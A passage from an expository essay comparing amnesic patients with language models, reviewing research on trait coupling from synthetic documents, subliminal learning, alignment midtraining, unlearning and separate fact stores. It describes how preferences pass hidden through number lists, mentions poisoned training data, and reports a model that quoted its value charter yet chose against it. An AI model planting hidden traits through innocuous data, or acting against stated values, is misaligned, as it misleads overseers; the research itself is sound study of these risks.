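Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents that linked each character's second habit to a third, without mentioning the first. Some linked a love of acacias to a love of Gumi, a city in South Korea. After training that dealt only with owls, the model named Gumi as its favourite city in every response. The third habit appeared in 71 per cent of responses for Quanquer and 64 per cent for Ducky. The researchers checked all 8,098 documents and found none that described the first and third habits together.

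### What the second habit depends on

Before the questions and answers, the model must have held information that linked owls to acacias, but it showed no preference for either. It is unclear whether the model still needed that information once the preference had appeared.

Two details suggest that the model drew on what it had learned from the documents. First, the question-and-answer stage froze the weights that the documents had changed and trained only a small addition to them, on answers that did not include trees. The link to acacias must therefore have come from the frozen weights. Second, the researchers could bring out the second habit without further training. When they told the model in a system prompt that it loved owls, it chose acacias in 56 per cent of responses. The figures for Quanquer and Ducky were 47 and 45 per cent, and a model that had not read the documents never showed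 the second habit. A model that responds like this to a sentence in its prompt is probably drawing on stored information about the character as it answers.

The Acaciawl documents also made the connection unusually easy to use, because the instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A person who knew such rules could get from owls to acacias, and from acacias to Gumi, by inference. The perfect score for Gumi may therefore come more from reasoning over stated facts than from traits that have combined into a personality.

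One result fits this explanation less well. Training on the second habit brought out the first in 100 per cent of responses for Acaciawl and 97 per cent for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. If the model looked up the character each time, it should have started to talk like a rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, which discouraged friendships in a plain style, may have taught the model not to use that voice.

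They also tried to prevent the second habit by unlearning. They applied NPO to 1,000 first-person answers that expressed it, then trained the model on the first habit as before. The first habit appeared in 98 to 100 per cent of responses and the second in none.

This shows that someone who knows about a coupling can block it, but the model unlearned the behaviour, not the documents. It may still have been able to say which tree Acaciawl liked, but the researchers did not test its recall of the documents at any stage. If the knowledge was intact, the model lost a disposition and kept the facts, like the models that Tang and Khanna trained not to give in to pressure.

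### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues described the opposite case, in which a model acquires a preference from training data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

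The student was not trained on any statement about anyone's love of owls, so it has no such fact to lose. Claparède's patient was probably in much the same position.

The preference passes easily from teacher to student only when both start with the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights, its liking for owls equals *w₁*, and the score that determines which numbers it writes equals *w₁* + *w₂*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *w₁*, which also changes the numbers it writes. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises both by the same amount, including *w₁*, and the student comes to like owls more.

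| Network | *w₁* | *w₂* | Liking for owls | Number score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher, trained to like owls | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Student from the same start, after matching the teacher's score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated model, before training | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Unrelated model, after matching the teacher's score | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The student's preference for owls doubles. The unrelated model's number score differed from the teacher's for reasons that had nothing to do with owls, so correcting the difference reduces that model's preference for owls.

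Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of rates at which the model's outputs on the lists change with each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. The proof covers only one small step from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that, in a small network that classifies images of digits, the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over many steps.

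In a real model, the connection between owls and particular numbers seems to be largely an accident of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. The transfer of the preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives.

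More recent experiments show that shared starting weights greatly help subliminal learning but are not strictly necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differed in initial weights, training data order, or both. They counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than every control student's, and measured how much the preference had grown in those runs.

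| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some of the signal does not depend on how the numbers are arranged. Tang and colleagues generated lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia model family and 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo family.

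What the student learns resembles the persona directions in the previous section. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers reset the student's activations along its own learned direction to their values in the original model, more than half of the preference disappeared.

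The preference can be tied to a narrow context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the prompt opened with the same system message as in training, but in only 13 per cent without that message, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The habits of Bayley's two amnesic patients were similarly tied to the situation in which they had practised. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, although Tang and colleagues did obtain it in Pythia by training all the weights.

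Subliminal learning shows that a model can acquire a preference without first acquiring facts about it. This is evidence against the view that a model infers all of its dispositions from what it knows. It does not test the objection from shared weights, which concerns facts that a model once held.

### Whether values from documents survive

Some developers train models on documents that describe good values, hoping that later training will bring those values out. This is called alignment midtraining. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such values last.

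The documents described an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one set, the clerks followed a charter that shares out the work fairly, and in the other they always chose the cheapest crew. Two models, each with 110 billion weights, read 190 million tokens from one set each and then went through ordinary instruction training. Both then saw 8,192 examples of the task in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. On new voyages where the cheapest crew was not the charter's choice, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, while the other model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

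A little contrary evidence was enough to undo those values, which had persisted through a good deal of unrelated training. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the other motive, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

The two versions of the charter model could still recall the charter's clauses about equally well, and they were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good answers, a model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

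A few contrary examples had therefore changed what the model did but not what it knew. They also did not change what it said about its values, which is a disposition too. This is a reason for caution about Hahm's experiment and most work on subliminal learning, because the researchers usually measured a preference by asking the model about it. For example, a model that names the acacia as its favourite tree might not choose one for a garden.

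Unrelated training can erode a value in a smaller model. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after ordinary instruction training on 5,000 examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also list survival through later fine-tuning among their contributions, which is hard to reconcile with the loss they report.

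Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but also work at OpenAI in which the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. How long a value lasts seems to depend on how much later training there is and whether that training conflicts with the value.

These experiments show that a value can disappear while the model retains the facts from the documents behind it. None of them removed the facts first, so they don't show whether the value could remain without them.

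### Learning a fear by being told

One might object that if a model can get a new preference just by reading about a character, facts and dispositions seem to belong to a single system rather than to independent ones.

The same argument would prove that people have only one system. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock whenever a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody received a shock, but the volunteers sweated more when they saw that colour, and brain scans showed a response in the left amygdala. Being told about the shock was enough to produce a response in the structure that Bechara's patient would have needed to learn a fear from experience.

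A scan shows only that the amygdala was active. In the same year, Funayama and colleagues tested people who had lost part of one temporal lobe, including the amygdala, to surgery. A sudden noise makes most people jump more if they have been told to expect a shock. Patients with damage on the left did not show this increase normally, while those with damage on the right did. When the patients looked at unpleasant pictures instead, damage on the right reduced the increase. The surgery also removes tissue near the amygdala, so the results don't prove that the amygdala alone was responsible. But they suggest that a verbal warning works through brain structures that do more than store the warning.

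One system can supply information to another without the two being the same. A gardener who reads in a book that a plant is poisonous may develop a habit of avoiding it, but the book does not contain that habit.

The volunteers in the instructed fear experiments still knew which colour meant a shock, so their fear can't show what happens when the fact is lost. People usually calm down quickly when an experimenter says that the shocks are over, which suggests that this fear still depends on what they believe. The Korsakoff patients in Johnson's experiment provide better evidence, because their liking for the "good guy" came from a biography that they later forgot. The liking seems to have lasted without the facts that influenced it, unless a faint memory remained.

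### An experiment that has yet to be done

No published study appears to have given a model a disposition through documents, removed its recall of those documents and then measured the disposition. The closest experiments use poisoned data, in which an attacker plants examples that cause unwanted behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which unlearning the poisoned examples often failed to remove the behaviour they caused. But those examples were designed to change behaviour rather than to state facts, and a model may never have been able to recall them.

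Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a procedure that makes a model indistinguishable from one trained without the chosen data. By that definition, perfect unlearning of the Acaciawl documents would also remove the taste for acacias, since a model that never read the documents doesn't have it. Because this result would follow from the definition, it wouldn't show whether the taste depends on the facts. The experiment has to remove what the model can recall and leave open what happens to the documents' other effects.

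Hahm's method would provide a good starting point:

1. Train a model on documents about Acaciawl that also give many arbitrary details, such as a birthplace and the names of neighbours. Check that the model can state these details and the character's tastes.
2. Train it to name the owl as its favourite animal, and confirm that it now prefers acacias too.
3. Remove its recall of the character, using questions such as "Which tree does Acaciawl like?" Leave out all questions about the model's own tastes, because these would train the disposition directly.
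4. Test recall again with new wording and multiple-choice questions.
5. Measure both preferences again, by asking about them and by giving the model choices in which they matter.

A second copy of the model should go through steps 1 and 2 and then unlearn a different character. If its preferences weaken as much as the first copy's, the cause is general damage from unlearning rather than the loss of particular facts. A third copy should get the owl training but never read about Acaciawl, to show how a model behaves without the facts.

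The experimenter must also check whether the facts are gone or only hidden. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the model's internal activity with that of a retrained model, and the third copy could serve as the comparison. Because the details are arbitrary, the experimenter can also run the relearning test described earlier. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, so the retraining for this test should not mention trees.

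If the preference disappears, putting a document about Acaciawl back in the prompt would help to explain why. If the preference for acacias returns with the document, the model has lost the information, not the ability to act on it. O'Neill and colleagues did something similar after teaching a model 20 facts in succession. With the relevant fact in the prompt, the model answered 74 per cent of questions that required using it, compared with 83 per cent before the lessons, so it could still use most facts it was given.

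The two preferences make it possible to tell three views apart. The researchers train the love of owls directly, but the love of acacias comes only from the documents.

| View | Love of owls after the facts are removed | Love of acacias after the facts are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and dispositions depend on nearly the same combinations of weights | Falls | Falls |
| A disposition that came from facts goes on using them | Stays | Falls |
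| A disposition that came from facts becomes independent of them | Stays | Stays |

The first view is the objection from shared weights. The experimenter could also remove the facts from another copy between steps 1 and 2, to distinguish the third view from a preference that never needed the facts. If facts matter only while a disposition forms, that copy should never come to like acacias.

Hahm's procedure would probably produce the middle row, because it froze the weights that linked owls to acacias and gave the model no practice in talking about trees. A fairer test of the third view would let all the weights change and have the model practise its new preference for a while before the facts were removed. The conversations that make a chatbot cautious already provide such practice. They also train the caution directly, as Hahm's second stage trained the love of owls, so losing any one fact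 about those conversations would be less likely to affect the caution.

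## Language models built with a separate store for facts

Facts about an invented character would be much easier to remove from a model that kept them in a separate store. Some recent models keep part of their factual knowledge in such a store, so premise 2 of the objection, that a language model holds its facts and its dispositions in the same weights, is partly false of them. An experimenter can switch off the store and test what remains, much as a neuropsychologist tests a patient after a lesion.

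### Facts in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to look facts up instead of memorising them. Later work calls these limited-memory language models. The method has four steps:

1. A helper model goes through the training text, here Wikipedia, and marks specific facts such as Napoleon's date of birth. Each fact becomes a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value. This produced 54.6 million entries.
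2. A program inserts a lookup request into the text before each marked fact.
3. The new model learns to predict the text and the requests, but the loss leaves out the facts themselves.
4. When the finished model writes a request, a program finds the closest entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

The third step keeps facts out of the weights. If M is the set of positions that hold looked-up facts, the loss is

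L = −Σ log *p*(token *t*), summed over every *t* outside M

Training therefore never rewards the model for predicting Napoleon's birthday. General knowledge, such as that people have mothers and birthplaces, stays in the weights.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written request with the model's internal state at the moment of lookup, which can carry more of the context. Both teams tested their models with lookups disabled. In the table, the standard model has the same size and training text but no database. FactScore is the percentage of statements in a generated biography that a reference source supports, and T-REx tests whether the model can fill in a fact missing from a sentence.

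| Model and test | Standard model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |

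The first column is a better guide to how many facts the weights still hold than the large drop in performance when the database is switched off. On T-REx, the two models without their databases scored 74 and 59 per cent of what the standard models did. Some of that is guesswork. For example, one item begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the correct answer is "actor", which a model could easily guess. On TriviaQA and PopQA the share was about 80 per cent, but the standard model answered so few questions correctly that there was little knowledge to keep out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

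Deleting particular facts worked better. Zhao and colleagues taught a model about 200 invented authors, then deleted the database entries for 5 per cent of the material. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never learned about those authors. The deletion did not harm the model's other abilities, whereas NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, reduced them. The loss on the authors' details had stayed high during training, so the weights had apparently not memorised them. A relearning attack should therefore recover little, unlike in most unlearned models.

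A model can fail to retrieve a fact even when it is in the database. Feldman and colleagues found that most of one model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. The model had also sometimes failed to look anything up, so forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Because anyone can read the entries in these models' databases, it is easy to check whether a fact has been lost or the model has failed to retrieve it.

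Both teams also gave their models standard tests of language understanding, and the models did about as well as ordinary language models. Neither team tested their models' preferences or values.

### Slots that few tokens use

A store can also be part of the model's own weights. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, a project at Meta, replaced some of a transformer's MLP layers with memory layers. A memory layer contains a large number of slots, each with a key and a value, and training sets both. For each token, the model computes a query *q*, finds the *k* slots whose keys match it best, and combines their values:

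*y* = Σ *sᵢvᵢ*, where *sᵢ* = *e*^(*q*·*kᵢ*) / Σ *e*^(*q*·*kⱼ*)

Both sums cover only the chosen slots. If four slots match the query with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, and *k* is 2, the first slot gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two don't affect the output, and training on this token doesn't change their values.

Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so each key consists of two halves, one from each of two lists of 1,024. The halves can be paired in about a million ways (1,024²), but the model only compares the first half of the query with one list and the second half with the other, which makes 2,048 comparisons.

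Berges and colleagues added about a million memory slots to a model with 1.3 billion weights, which raised its TriviaQA score from 32.6 to 42.9. With 64 million slots, it scored 62.1, close to the 64.0 of a model with seven billion ordinary weights. Its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning rose less, from 72.7 to 77.3, though guessing alone would score 50 on that test. The slots evidently help a model hold facts, but the researchers did not report removing them, so the results don't show how many facts depended on the slots alone.

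Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used such a layer to reduce forgetting. They taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing only the 500 slots most specific to each batch of text. They ranked slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (share of this batch's lookups that use the slot) × log((*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1))

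*B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and *b* is how many of them use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 use scores zero, because log 1 is 0. For a slot that only nine use, the logarithm is about 4.6. The slot that every batch uses probably helps with grammar or general knowledge, so the method leaves it unchanged.

To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues used NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions unrelated to the new facts.

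| What training changed | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| A small added set of weights (LoRA) | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The slot method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. Part of its advantage came from using a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser.

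A separate memory layer did not prevent forgetting by itself. When the researchers updated every slot that a batch used, the model forgot much more, because some of those slots also served other purposes. Learning one fact can require changing only a few slots. A question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* shared 169 slots with the training statements, and changing 25 was enough for the model to answer "Vienna". In effect, the method searches the store for parts that few other texts use, as the curvature edit searched MLP layers for such directions.

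*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models already trained without them. It too reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged arithmetic reasoning.

These experiments measured whether the model kept its old facts and reasoning ability after learning new facts, but not whether it kept its manner or preferences. Lin and colleagues mention learning a user's preference from a single message as a possible use, so they don't regard the slots as only for facts.

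### Tables indexed by the last few words

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a different approach from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In a memory layer, the model's internal state determines which slots to use, whereas in Engram the last few tokens determine which rows of a table the model reads, regardless of the rest of the text.

Engram first treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token. A fixed formula then turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers. Unrelated phrases can land on the same row by accident, so Engram uses eight formulas for each length and joins the rows they select. The model turns the joined rows into a key *k* and a value *v*, and compares the key with its current state *h*:

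α = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the two lists of numbers, which the model first rescales to a standard size, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model then adds approximately α*v* to its state. If the quantity in brackets is 3, α is 0.95 and the model adds nearly all of the value, while at −3, α is only 0.05. This gate lets the model ignore a row that doesn't fit the context. It tends to open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way".

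Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion weights, 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables, and compared it with a model of the same size without tables. The two scored about the same on factual questions. The model with tables scored 50.7 on TriviaQA and 19.4 on PopQA, and the other scored 48.8 and 19.2. When the researchers suppressed the tables' output, the first model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on several factual tests, including 29 per cent on TriviaQA, but 81 to 93 per cent on tests of reading comprehension. The model had apparently stored many facts in its tables that it would otherwise have stored in its main weights.

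The researchers focused on these two kinds of test because they were the extremes. A model that has always had its tables may behave erratically without them, which makes intermediate results hard to interpret. The tables also do more than hold facts, since they raised scores on a set of mixed reasoning tasks by five points, more than they raised scores on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues think this is because early layers no longer have to work out what a familiar phrase refers to, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning.

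Two models released since then use tables of this kind, which take up 40 per cent of the file for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 28 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row of the tables to zero in both models.

| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, tables at zero | Qwen, intact | Qwen, tables at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
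| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NaturalQuestions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Chinese exam questions | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's released model lost 70 per cent of its score on obscure subjects but only 17 per cent on TriviaQA. The earlier Engram model had lost 71 per cent on TriviaQA. DeepSeek's released model probably had much more training, which would have given its main weights more chances to learn well-known facts. Qwen's model kept two thirds of its score even on obscure subjects. So in models that people use, a separate store can hold many rare facts while the main weights still hold most common ones.

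Without its tables, DeepSeek's model still gave well-formed answers, but the facts in them were wrong. Some people with Korsakoff's syndrome similarly fill gaps in their memory by confidently making things up.

Chen and colleagues also found that milder damage affects rare facts first. When they rounded the table entries to about one bit per number, DeepSeek's model lost 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA subjects and 1.5 on the most popular quarter. Its answer to who wrote *The Pianoplayers* changed from Anthony Burgess to Ellen Gilchrist. The curvature edit had a similar effect in ordinary MLP layers.

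### Choosing where an ordinary network learns

In the two-weight network at the start, deleting one weight harmed both recall and the disposition. Gradient routing tries to train a network so that deleting some weights will harm only one ability. Alex Cloud, whose later work on subliminal learning the previous section described, introduced the method with colleagues. In its simplest form, it multiplies each step of training by a mask:

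*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂L/∂*w*

The mask *m* is 1 if the current text may change the weight *w*, and 0 otherwise. The trainer decides which texts may change which weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead masked the error signals passing back through chosen layers, which has a similar effect.

They tested the method on a small transformer that learned to write children's stories. They wanted to make it bad at stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the training data. They added extra units to some layers and, on selected words in the forest stories, steered learning towards these units and away from the original ones. After training, they deleted the extra units and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this worked better than leaving the labelled stories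 out of training.

It could do better because learning from unlabelled text also tends to collect in the chosen region, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they steered learning about the word "California" towards a single number in its internal state. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not steered learning about those words.

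Later work found that keeping knowledge in one part of a model does not make it safe to remove. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used masks to confine repeated passages to certain MLP units. The resulting model was worse than a standard one even with those units intact. As training went on, deleting them harmed its predictions of other text more, presumably because the rest of the network had come to rely on them.

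*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to prevent such reliance. Text on the unwanted subject can change only the chosen weights. Training sets those weights to zero for some of the other text, so the network also learns to work without them. Deleting them at the end therefore leaves the network in a condition it was trained for, whereas a patient's brain has no such preparation for a stroke.

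Of the designs in this section, only gradient routing was published with tests of dispositions. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to move around a grid with two kinds of target, Diamond and Ghost, so that it learned to reach each kind using a different module. Deleting the Ghost module made the network head for Diamond. The method worked even when only 1 per cent of the training data had labels. Going to one target rather than the other is a preference in a very thin sense, but it is a standing tendency to act.

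*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that learns from rewards. The model has two small sets of added weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector finds unwanted behaviour in an example, training changes only the second set, and doubles that change so that the total change to the model stays about the same size. The experimenters can then remove the second set and run the model with the first.

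Both experiments removed a disposition. Neither removed facts to see whether a disposition would survive.

### How closely these models resemble patients

Setting a table to zero is more like a lesion than fine-tuning is, because it disables one component and leaves every other weight unchanged. In DeepSeek's model, at least, the loss is also selective. But the lost facts are mostly general knowledge about obscure subjects, acquired over a long training, and amnesic patients usually keep much of their old general knowledge, so a model without its tables is more like someone with semantic dementia. Lin and colleagues' slots take in one new fact at a time, which makes them more like the fast-learning hippocampus. However, the researchers did not clear the slots afterwards to see what the model would lose.

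None of these models has a second store corresponding to the amygdala. The main weights handle language, reasoning and many facts, as well as any dispositions the model has, so without them the model couldn't use the facts in its separate store. Switching off the fact store can therefore produce only a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation, an experimenter would also have to remove a disposition from the main weights, perhaps with a persona edit, and show that the model could still use the fact store.

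The main weights may also not hold all of a model's dispositions. Engram's gate opens for set phrases, which are part of a chatbot's manner, so a model that had lost its tables might be less effusive or less polite as well as less informed. An experimenter could easily check this with the released models by giving each one the same questions about preferences and the same rude or dangerous requests before and after setting its tables to zero. None of the studies of databases, memory layers or Engram tables discussed here did so.

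Limited-memory models might come closest to the patients, because most of the patients never stored the facts. Suppose such a model is trained on documents about Acaciawl, the invented character who loves acacias. The tree's name is stored in the database and is excluded from the training loss. The surrounding sentences are still included in the loss, so an admiring description of yellow blossom and shade would change the weights. With the database off, the model might be unable to name Acaciawl's favourite tree and yet choose acacias for a garden. It would resemble Bechara's patient with hippocampal damage, who acquired the reaction but not the facts.
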